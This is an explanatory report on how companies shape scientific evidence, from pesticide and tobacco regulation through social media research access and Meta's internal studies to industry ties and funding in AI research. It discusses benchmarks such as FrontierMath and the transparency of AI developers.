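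A company and its laboratory must both notify the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) before starting a study commissioned to support an application. Suppose a company orders three studies of a new sweetener, dislikes one result and submits the other two. EFSA can see that the third study exists and can refuse to accept the application until the company supplies it or gives a valid reason for leaving it out. The company would need the laboratory's help to hide the study from the start.

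The European Commission's *Reinforcing trust in scientific studies on food products* gives the new rule's purpose as ensuring that companies "do not hold back unfavourable studies". Repeating Mie and Rudén's comparison of American and European pesticide files, with applications made since 2021, would be a good test of whether it works.

The rule applies only to studies that a company commissions to support an application, so a company could still describe early work as exploratory and notify only the studies it expects to go well. The company also still chooses which questions to study. In serious controversies, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission its own studies, which is the part of the rule closest to what the petitioners wanted.

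### Transparency rules aimed at public science

Companies have also promoted transparency rules that apply mainly to government research. *Legislating "sound science"* (Baba, Cook and colleagues, 2005) describes how Philip Morris sponsored meetings on "research integrity" and helped draft laws on data access and data quality. The company wanted to get the confidential data behind studies of second-hand smoke and reanalyse it using standards written by industry.

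The Data Quality Act, or Information Quality Act, takes up two paragraphs of a spending bill that Congress passed in December 2000. It requires federal agencies to ensure the quality of the information they publish and to answer complaints about it. Sharfstein's *Learning to Love the Data Quality Act* identifies the Act's author as Jim Tozzi, a former budget official whose Center for Regulatory Effectiveness received industry funding. In UCSF's *Unprecedented industry-backed laws limit public safety, study shows* (2005), Bero points out that industry's own research does not have to meet the Act's standards.

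The weedkiller atrazine shows how a company can use the Act. Some university studies had found that it disrupted the sexual development of frogs, and others had not. The manufacturer then turned to the Act and to Tozzi, according to a *Washington Post* article quoted by the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness in *'Data Quality' Law Is Nemesis Of Regulation* (2004). Tozzi's complaint argued that the EPA could not rely on evidence of hormone disruption while the government had no officially accepted test for it. The EPA accepted much the same reasoning in 2003 and let sales continue. The demand for reliable tests thus became a reason to disregard a possible harm until a standard test existed.

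Defenders of the Act reply that agencies make mistakes too, and that the public should be able to challenge them. Even the critic Rena Steinzor asked, in Scientific American's *A Regulation on Regulations*, who could argue with the idea that data should be correct. The worst fears about the Act did not come true. Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the FDA, counts only 81 complaints to the US health department in 25 years, and people whose complaints are rejected cannot appeal to the courts under the Act. He now urges public-health groups to use the Act against unsupported government statements. The Trump administration has cited it to justify changing a government web page's statement that vaccines do not cause autism.

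The EPA's "secret science" rule, proposed in April 2018 and made final on 6 January 2021, would have gone further. It required the agency to give less weight to studies whose underlying data were not public, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. Supporters argued that people who bear the cost of a regulation should be able to check the science behind it. Mistakes can go unnoticed when data are hidden, as Yano's reanalysis of the Japanese smoking study showed.

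But studies of people often depend on a promise to keep medical records private, and the rule would have counted that promise against them. Animal tests involve no such promise, so the rule could have favoured the kind of study that companies usually pay for. The Six Cities reanalysis is a better answer to the supporters' concern, because an independent team checked the data thoroughly without publishing anyone's records.

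A federal court struck down the rule on 1 February 2021, according to the EPA. E&E News' *Judge scraps Trump's 'secret science' rule* reports that the new administration had asked for this, arguing that the agency lacked the authority to issue the rule. The decision did not settle whether such a rule would be good policy. In May 2025, an executive order on "gold standard science" again directed agencies to publish the data behind influential research, subject to privacy and other laws.

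### The stage each safeguard protects

| Safeguard | Stage it protects | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Good Laboratory Practice | Recording of data | Questions, design and unpublished studies |
| Health Effects Institute | Choice of question, funding, publication | Research its sponsors fund elsewhere |
| Trial registration | Publication, choice of outcome | Poor designs, and entries nobody checks |
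| Disclosure | Interpretation | Readers who cannot judge the size of the bias |
| Italian levy | Choice of question, funding | Companies' own trials, and government pauses |
| EU study notification | Submission to the regulator | Studies not meant for an application |
| Data access and quality laws | Access to data, interpretation | Companies' own research |

Most of these safeguards, like the American duty to report chemical risks, take effect only after a company has decided what to study. The tobacco archive opened decades after the decisions it documents. Only HEI and the Italian levy regularly let someone other than the companies choose the research question, though the C8 panel did so once for a single chemical. HEI and the levy both need steady funding that the companies do not control, which makes them more expensive than a register and easier for a government to suspend.

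## Social media, 2012 to 2026

Most of these safeguards depend on outsiders being able to obtain the product and test it. A toxicologist can buy weedkiller and feed it to rats, but nobody outside Facebook can look up what the platform showed its users last week. A social media platform collects data on its effects, including what each person saw, how long they looked and what they did next. The company owns that data and decides who may see it.

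The company can also experiment on people more easily than any university. In January 2012 Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether emotions spread between friends. The effect was tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand. Users learned of the experiment only in 2014, when a journal published the results.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that platforms are more likely than most firms to notice harm during their ordinary work. Content moderation, for example, shows how often harmful posts appear. But the platforms' researchers usually work under non-disclosure agreements and need company approval to publish.

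### Access to the data

Until the mid-2010s, most platforms let researchers download data through application programming interfaces (APIs), which allow one program to request data from another. Access shrank after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, when it emerged that a political consultancy had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. An academic had collected the data through a quiz app, so Facebook had a real privacy reason to be stricter with researchers, though it was less strict with some private companies.

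In 2021 Twitter opened its full archive to approved academics free of charge. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, it announced the end of free access. Twitter, now called X, told some researchers to delete the data they already held or pay $42,000 a month. In August 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed journalists and researchers which public posts were spreading. Researchers have to apply to use its replacement, the Meta Content Library.

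Outsiders can also collect public posts with automated tools, a practice called scraping. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, after the group used scraped data to report a rise in hate speech under Musk. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, but the cost of defending such a case could deter a small research group.

Researchers who do get data from a company have to trust that it is complete. Academics who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook, waited almost two years for their data. They had produced several papers before it emerged that the data left out nearly half of the relevant users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that this was deliberate, but nobody outside Facebook had another dataset to check theirs against.

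The APIs also influenced which questions researchers could study. They provided data on what people posted, but very little on what people saw or how the platform ranked it, so researchers wrote more about users' behaviour than about the platform's design. This had a similar effect to distraction research, even if no company intended it.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 gives researchers rights to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, even if the companies are unwilling to share it. Researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. For internal data, they apply to a national regulator, which can require the company to provide it. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and study a "systemic risk", such as harm to children or elections.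 The company can object that the request would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it must then propose another way to meet the request.

Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, as at the Health Effects Institute, the company does not choose the researcher or the question. Researchers' right to internal data took effect only on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules came into force, and the first enforcement concerned public data. That October, the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made public data too hard for researchers to obtain. On 5 December 2025 it issued the first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Act allows fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that slow delivery and faulty data could be recurring problems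 under the Act too.

### The studies of the 2020 election

Before researchers had any right of access to platform data, Meta let a selected group study Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. It chose two academics with existing ties to the company, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, to lead the work. They could choose their team only from people who had taken part in Social Science One. Meta covered the research costs but did not pay the academics, who had final control over the content of the papers. Meta's staff handled the raw data, and Meta had to approve every experimental design.

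The team registered its plans in advance and published the first four papers in July 2023. Three reported experiments in which researchers changed the feeds of thousands of consenting users for about three months. A later paper reported on people who left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks.

| Change | Effect on what people saw | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, instead of the usual ranking | More political and untrustworthy content | No significant change in polarisation or political knowledge |
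| No reshared posts | Less political news, including from untrustworthy sources | Less knowledge of the news, no significant change in polarisation |
| About a third fewer posts from like-minded sources | More varied sources, less uncivil language | No measurable change in eight attitudes |
| Leaving the platform | None of its content | Little or no change in polarisation |

People who left Facebook also reported fewer votes for Donald Trump, but the difference did not meet the study's strict threshold for statistical significance. The fourth of the 2023 papers mapped what 208 million Americans could see. It found that conservatives and liberals saw largely different political news, and that conservatives saw most of the stories that fact-checkers had rated false.

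These large, careful experiments are good evidence that a few months of a different feed does not change an individual's politics much. They are much weaker evidence about how social media has affected politics over a decade, because someone whose feed changes still lives among friends, journalists and politicians whose feeds have not changed. Kehoe's comparisons had a similar weakness, since his control subjects had also absorbed lead.

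Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but not a model for future collaborations. He described the academics' position as "independence by permission". They could publish whatever they found, but they depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed.

Researchers also disagree about how much temporary changes to the news feed affected the results. Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content around the election, and according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the papers did not disclose this when they were published. The *New York Times* had reported one of them in November 2020. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues estimated that views of misinformation fell by about a quarter while the temporary changes were in force.

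Suppose that untrustworthy sources normally supply 10 per cent of posts in Facebook's usual feed and 8 per cent in a feed that shows the newest posts first. If emergency measures cut the usual feed's share to 6 per cent and leave the other at 8 per cent, an experiment run while they are in place will show that Facebook's ranking protects people from misinformation, although it normally does the opposite. The result would still be correct for the months studied, because the researchers assigned people to the feeds at random and ran both at the same time. But readers mostly wanted to know what happens in normal times, and reviewers who had not heard of the measures could not ask whether the results applied then.

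### Meta's internal research

Much of what outsiders know about Meta's own studies comes from leaks and lawsuits. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave thousands of internal pages to the *Wall Street Journal*, Congress and regulators. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the survey figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the affected girls thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt.

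Meta's correction was fair, and a survey of what teenagers believe cannot establish what Instagram does to them. But Meta had not published the research, while its scientists had published papers suggesting that Facebook helped people grieve, live longer and vote. Those findings may all be true. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also know of no paper in which Facebook reported a failed measure against hate speech, which would be surprising if the company had published everything it tried. This looks like selective publication, but nobody outside the company can count the unpublished studies.

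Meta's internal research also found that 10.5 per cent of the content in the feeds of teenagers with body image issues was "eating disorder adjacent", compared with 3.3 per cent for other teenagers. In a project run with the non-profit Center for Open Science, Meta agreed to give four outside laboratories data on teenagers' use of its platforms. The laboratories are not allowed to ask which posts the teenagers saw, so they cannot check Meta's finding.

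In 2025 four current and former employees gave Congress documents about Meta's virtual-reality headsets. Staff had worried since 2017 that children were lying about their age to use the headsets. The whistleblowers said that Meta had deleted or edited evidence of harm to children, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Privacy law does restrict what companies may keep about young children, so a deletion alone proves little. The alleged legal advice is more serious because researchers who followed it would not have collected the evidence in the first place.

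### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta and the survey company Nielsen ran an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. The results became public in November 2025 through a court filing by American school districts. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that, according to internal documents quoted in the filing, participants felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others. Meta stopped the work and did not publish it. Internally, it attributed the result to the "existing media narrative" about the company. One researcher insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison, and another worried that keeping quiet would resemble what tobacco companies had done.

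Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that Meta stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the pilot was meant to overcome participants' expectations but had failed to do so. This objection is reasonable, because people who give up Facebook know they have done so, and those who have read that it makes people miserable may report feeling better only because they expect to.

Other experiments suggest that the result was not a fluke. Hunt Allcott and colleagues, who did not work for Meta, reported in 2020 that the well-being of people paid to leave Facebook for four weeks improved slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The 2020 election project later found an improvement of 0.06 standard deviations after six weeks. Participants in both studies also knew that they had left Facebook, so their expectations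 could have affected the results. Meta was better placed than anyone to solve this problem, because it could have recruited people who agreed to unspecified changes, altered what some of them saw, and asked everyone how they felt.

Publishing Mercury would probably not have changed scientists' estimates much, since Allcott's team had already reported a similar effect. The study matters more for judging what Meta told officials. The filing alleges that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Mercury was a one-week study of Facebook and would not have given Congress that number, so it contradicts Meta's statement less clearly than the filing suggests. Legislators would surely still have wanted to know about it.

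The filing, Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), is one side's argument, and Meta says it relies on "cherry-picked quotes". About 12 pages cover what Meta knew about harm, and only 3 cover what YouTube knew. The difference may be because YouTube knew less or because its staff wrote less down.

The plaintiffs also say the platforms tried to pay children's organisations to defend the platforms' safety in public. In one document, TikTok officials boasted that the National PTA, a parents' and teachers' group they sponsored, would "do whatever we want". After the court unsealed more exhibits in January 2026, the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the large technology companies, made a similar accusation about the Family Online Safety Institute.

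### Scholars' ties to the platforms

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, tried to measure the extent of industry ties in academic work. They collected 295 papers on social media, by 1,210 authors, from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They searched public records for any year in which an author had worked for, received money from, or published with employees of Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted a tie as disclosable if it fell within the period set by the journal's rules, which is three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*.

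| Measure | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a company employee as an author | 8% | 5 to 12% |
| Papers that declare a competing interest | 13% | 10 to 17% |
| Papers with a tie identifiable anywhere in the text | 20% | 15 to 25% |
| Papers with at least one author who has a disclosable tie | 49% | 43 to 55% |
| Papers handled by an academic editor with such a tie | 35% | 27 to 42% |
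| Named reviewers with such a tie | 30% | 20 to 40% |

Authors declared no competing interests in 227 of the papers, but 42 per cent of these papers had a disclosable tie. The most common kind was an earlier collaboration, which many academics may not consider a conflict.

The 49 per cent figure counts every paper with at least one author who had an industry tie, so it does not mean that half the field works with industry. Only 21 per cent of the authors had a tie. If they formed teams of four at random, 61 per cent of papers would have at least one tied author (1 − 0.79⁴). The actual figure is lower, probably because people with ties often write together.

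The companies' support went to relatively few people. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted each year of funding from, or collaboration with, each company, and found that a tenth of the authors accounted for 79 per cent of the total. Authors with three or more papers in the collection were likely to have a tie, and those with six or more almost always did. Papers with ties received about twice as much attention from both academics and the public as other papers did. It is unclear from the study whether better data, publicity or the authors' fame explains the difference.

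The findings about editors are more troubling, because editors help decide which independent work gets published. The study identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers, and 34 per cent of these editors had a disclosable tie. None of the published papers mentioned an editor's tie. Editors with ties handled papers by their recent co-authors in 11 per cent of cases, and the study found no such cases among the other editors.

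Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80 per cent of the papers had a tie among the authors, editors or reviewers. This estimate is much less certain than the 49 per cent because it assumes that anonymous reviewers have ties as often as the 82 who agreed to be named. They also report that 194 papers had known author or editor ties, which would put the total nearer 83 per cent, but a count of about 174 fits the published estimate better. Some ties, such as a reviewer having once written a paper with a Google employee, may have had no effect on the work.

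The study divided the papers into five groups by topic and found more ties than expected in research on how people share misinformation, and fewer in research on how platforms and networks behave. The misinformation group included many experiments on why people share false headlines, which focused on users rather than platform design. This pattern fits distraction research or industrial selection, but researchers who model networks may just need less help from companies. In research on mental health, the main subject of the lawsuits, ties were about as common as in the whole collection.

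The study does not compare the conclusions of papers with and without industry ties, so it does not measure a funding effect. It covers only prominent journals, and it cannot show whether companies seek out successful scientists or help to make them successful. It probably misses many ties. The researchers found that only 14 per cent of the years of company funding listed on editors' CVs appeared in public records.

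Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not release their data or code because either would identify individuals. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check the count. The researchers also declared ties of their own. For example, two of them belong to a university centre that has received money from Microsoft.

### The lawsuits

Families, school districts and states have brought thousands of cases against the platforms. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said they had addicted her as a child. Daily Journal's *Meta reaches settlement before first federal social media addiction bellwether trial* reports that Meta, YouTube, Snap and TikTok settled with a Kentucky school district before a federal trial due in June. The next such trial, brought by the Tucson school district in Arizona, is due in January 2027.

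A group of states took Meta to trial in August, accusing it of concealing what it knew about teen social media addiction (The Irish Times, *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction*, 2026). About a week later, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children. The deal settled claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Law360's *In re*, a legal news page that follows the federal cases, gives the number as 29, perhaps because the other states had sued separately.

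The settlement spared the states long litigation, but it ended the trial before the court could decide whether Meta had hidden research. The federal tobacco case, by contrast, ended in a judgment with findings of fact. The public record on Meta still consists mostly of documents the plaintiffs selected and the company's replies.

### The plan to discredit Haidt

More documents emerged after the settlement. Meta had withheld some by claiming attorney-client privilege, as the tobacco companies had done. The judge called some of Meta's redactions in its trial exhibits "entirely inappropriate".

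Newly unredacted Meta papers from late October describe an internal goal to "get the academic community to disavow" the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. Haidt blames social media for a decline in teenagers' mental health, and made that case in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt* (Heer, 2026) reports that one executive hoped to get "Gellman", presumably the statistician Andrew Gelman, to write "a take-down piece".

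*What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Meta researchers who complained that lawyers were trying to block or redesign their study of young people's emotions with the University of Chicago. They asked, "If the study only included questions about social support/positive outcomes would legal approve?" They understood that the lawyers would not approve any study that followed people over time, and asked whether they could do one that was not specifically about Facebook or Instagram. A study with those limits could have been well run and accurately reported, but it would have had little chance of finding that Meta's products harmed anyone.

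Meta's staff also planned to involve the National Academies of Sciences, which advise the American government, in an assessment of social media and young people's mental health. O'Connor (2026), in *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*, quotes their hope to "greatly shape the nature of the questions they will explore". If that failed, they considered working with another group and excluding any evaluation of product features. O'Connor co-wrote the study of the 295 papers and is a committed critic of the industry, but the passages she quotes are fairly clear about what the staff wanted. They do not show that the Academies agreed to it. A committee of the Academies later found only small effects and weak associations between social media and health, but also called for researchers to have better access to platform data.

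### Scholars who disagree with Haidt

Several academics who had criticised Haidt then came under suspicion. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, had written in *Nature* that science did not support his claim that digital technology was causing an epidemic of mental illness. *The Times* of London linked her criticism to the Meta notes. Odgers (2026) replied in *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation* that Meta does not fund her research and had never approached her to influence what she says. She had published a sceptical review of the evidence in 2020, four years before Haidt's book. Heer found no direct reference to her in the notes. Gelman said that nobody at Meta had ever contacted him about Haidt or his work.

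The technology researcher danah boyd, who writes her name in lower case, also denied any part in the plan. In *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt* (boyd, 2026), she calls Meta "unethical to the core" but says her research with teenagers has convinced her that technology does not explain their problems. She has never worked for Meta, but she has worked for other technology companies, including Microsoft. Because Microsoft owns LinkedIn, the study of 295 papers would count her as tied to industry for some years after she left. Readers should know about such a tie and may want to check her evidence more carefully, but the tie does not make her wrong.

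Agreeing with a company is weak evidence of working for it. Suppose a company has secretly recruited 5 of the 100 academics in a field, and all 5 publicly doubt that its product is harmful. If 38 of the other 95 doubt it too, based on their own reading of the evidence, then only 5 of the 43 doubters work for the company, and an accusation against one chosen at random would be wrong 88 per cent of the time. Honest doubt could easily be that common in the debate over social media, because the published effects are small and experts disagree about what causes them.

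The evidence could be skewed even if the denials are true and Odgers, boyd and Gelman are honest. A company can promote the work of scholars who already agree with it and never contact them, as in Weatherall and colleagues' model of selective sharing. To detect this, an investigator would have to examine whom the company funded, who received its data and whose papers it sent to officials.

False accusations can also skew the evidence. In *'No One Paid Me to Disagree With Jonathan Haidt'*, Heer (2026) believes the scholars but expects many people will not, now that the notes are public. According to boyd, representatives of the National Academies told her she could not talk to their committee members because Haidt had called her a corporate shill. If that is right, a committee weighing the evidence on teenagers and social media lost the chance to question a researcher who had spent years interviewing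 teenagers.

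## Who produces the evidence about AI risk

Outsiders can test an AI model more easily than they can study a social media feed, because anyone with an account can ask a chatbot questions and record the answers. But only the developer can see what hundreds of millions of other people ask the chatbot and how it replies.

Companies also build nearly all the leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models released in 2025, which the research group Epoch AI selected by hand. Industry produced 87 of them and universities produced one. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models.

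In 2024 universities produced 68 per cent of AI publications and industry only 11.5 per cent. Industry's share of the 100 most-cited papers fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. Despite publishing less, companies have an advantage because they control what researchers need to study the most capable models.

It is harder to say who holds the computing power. Stanford HAI breaks down the world's AI chips by manufacturer, with Nvidia at over 60 per cent, but not by which AI developer controls them. Industry's models do take the most computing power to train, and a university could rarely afford to retrain one with a single thing changed.

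*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists other evidence that only the companies have: logs of how models respond to different users, reports of safety incidents, the data used to fine-tune models, and internal test results. Outsiders mostly have to wait for an incident to reach the press, or study old and heavily summarised collections of chats. Even a developer may not see everything. Anthropic's Clio system, which analyses conversations while protecting users' privacy, covered the company's consumer app but not traffic from businesses that had built its models into their products.

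In October 2025 OpenAI estimated from its chat logs that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. The figure does not show whether ChatGPT made anyone more or less likely to attempt suicide. Nobody outside OpenAI could have produced the estimate or can check it, because only the company has the logs.

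### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use.

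Transparency scores fell partly because the index changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. But some developers also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 and withheld both in 2025.

Companies were more open about their safety tests, though they seldom gave enough detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer. (One of the index's lead authors took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores.)

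### The comparison with tobacco

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) made the first systematic comparison between technology companies' funding of universities and the tobacco industry's. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no tobacco ties who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke. Abdalla and Abdalla took four possible purposes of such funding from the tobacco literature: to look socially responsible, to influence universities' events and decisions, to influence what individual scientists study, and to find sympathetic academics. They found parallels for all four, but did not claim that technology companies had these purposes in mind, because no lawsuit had opened the companies' files.

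They also looked up the finances of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. "Any tie" in the table includes student fellowships, internships and past jobs as well as direct funding.

| Professors | Tie | No tie | Unknown | Share of known cases | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, direct funding | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% |
| AI, direct funding | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% |
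| AI ethics, direct funding | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% |
| All, any tie | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47% |
| AI, any tie | 75 | 10 | 50 | 88% | 56% |
| AI ethics, any tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65% |

Later writers have often dropped the unknown cases. For example, Hiscott (2025) reports in *Smokescreen* that 88 per cent of all the AI professors and 97 per cent of all the ethics professors had ties, but these are shares of the known cases only. The true figure for ethics could be anywhere from 65 per cent, if none of the 16 unknown professors had a tie, to 98 per cent, if all of them did. The shares of known cases are probably too high, because one grant mentioned on a web page was enough to establish a tie, while ruling one out took a fairly complete CV.

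The counts don't suggest that companies singled out ethics researchers, since they had funded the same share of AI professors in general. The "any tie" category also counts a summer internship 15 years ago the same as a large current grant. Like the later count of ties in social media research, these figures don't measure a funding effect. But they show that a government looking for an AI ethics expert at these four universities would have had trouble finding one who could be shown never to have taken the industry's money.

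### Research before release and harms in use

To find out what companies and universities study, Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 of them as safety or reliability research.

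The companies concentrated on questions that arise before a model's release, mainly testing and alignment, which means training a model to behave as intended. Research on bias came mostly from universities. Strauss and colleagues searched for words linked to high-risk uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4 per cent of the companies' generative AI papers had any of these words in their titles or abstracts.

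The universities' figure was only 6 per cent, however, so the gap between the two groups is much smaller than the gap in the literature as a whole. After adjustment for shared authorship, 8 of the companies' 1,527 papers were on misinformation, compared with 53 of the universities' 3,578. The companies published proportionately more on factual and coding errors, with 24 papers to the universities' 28. Neither group had a paper on addiction to chatbots or on people forming relationships with them. Commercial incentives may explain why the companies neglected these subjects, but a simpler explanation for the universities is that they lack the data.

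The study probably understates companies' safety work because it left out system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, which contain much of their work on misuse. Still, the companies' choice of topics affects research elsewhere. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities, and young researchers tend to copy successful work, as they did in Holman and Bruner's model of industrial selection.

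Many independent researchers blame a lack of access. In the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (October 2026), 72 per cent of the AI researchers surveyed called developers' lack of transparency a major barrier to their work. The Coalition campaigns for access to data and surveyed only its own members, who take no money from the large technology companies. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how common the problem is among AI researchers in general.

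### Disputes over particular studies

In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on AI ethics, left the company after a dispute about a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers had asked her to withdraw the paper or take Google employees' names off it. Gebru set conditions and said she would agree a date to leave if Google did not meet them. Google treated this as an immediate resignation, while Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that she had submitted the paper for review a day before its deadline and that it ignored relevant work, such as research on making models more efficient. The paper came out at a conference three months later.

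The rules that came to light that month could have had a wider effect. Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics", and that a manager had told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in one study, adding that this did not mean hiding real challenges. Google declined to comment on the report, though Dean had told staff that the company was improving its review process. Companies have ordinary reasons to review papers before publication, such as protecting trade secrets. But Abdalla and Abdalla point out that Google's researchers had to consult its policy and public relations teams on certain subjects, and these teams are poorly placed to judge whether a finding is correct.

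Forecasts of AI risk often rely on tests of what models can do. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for it and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, but admitted that it should have negotiated harder. Epoch also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and an OpenAI researcher said the company had not used them to guide its models' development.

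When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10 per cent. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, so Epoch's lower score is not evidence of cheating. Keeping the funding quiet was still harmful, because outsiders could not take OpenAI's access to the problems into account until after the announcement.

*Wired* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on AI's economic costs, such as lost jobs, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, had written to colleagues about a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for OpenAI. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish on them, because it was releasing the technology. A spokesman said the team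 did rigorous work and had widened its scope. If the former employees are right, OpenAI has published selectively, and outsiders can't check what it left out, just as they can't at Meta.

OpenAI offered up to $2 million in grants for research on AI and mental health a week after its lawyers had denied that the company was to blame for the suicide of a California teenager. Matias and Epps (*Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, 2025) object that each grant was worth only $5,000 to $100,000, whereas the median project grant from America's National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918 in 2024. They expect small studies to give inconclusive results, which would make the science look uncertain. They also note that grieving families had refused to talk to scientists funded by the companies the families blamed.

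OpenAI presented the grants as support for research outside the company. A small grant can pay for a useful pilot study or an analysis of existing records. But OpenAI offered money without the usage records, which is a more serious complaint than the size of the grants. Even with a much larger grant, a psychologist could not see what distressed users had typed and how ChatGPT had answered.

Hidden funding can also affect what legislators read. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how Eric Schmidt, then a senior Google executive, cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it. Google dismissed criticism from the Campaign for Accountability, a policy group, because Google's rival Oracle had given the group money. Google was right that readers should know about Oracle's money, and for the same reason Congress should have known that Google funded the paper Schmidt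 cited.

### News reports and public comments

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate influence, including lobbying, private meetings, hiring former officials, funding research and playing down harms. They found 249 instances in 100 news articles, and only 11 of the articles contained none. The most frequent justification for the companies' positions, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

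These numbers depend heavily on which articles Birhane and colleagues read. They drew 25 at random from a collection that experts had made while discussing corporate influence, and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the experts' articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. Applying the list of patterns also took a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 they had no patterns in common until they discussed their differences and agreed on a final set. The study is good evidence that journalists have reported many kinds of corporate influence, but Birhane and colleagues make clear that they did not measure how much influence companies have.

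*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from the American government, and counted the sources that each comment cited. Businesses cited less than every other group except individuals, whereas we would expect their comments to be full of citations if companies were overwhelming officials with technical material. The table compares each group's citation rate to that of businesses, for comments of equal length.

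| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 | 1.2 |

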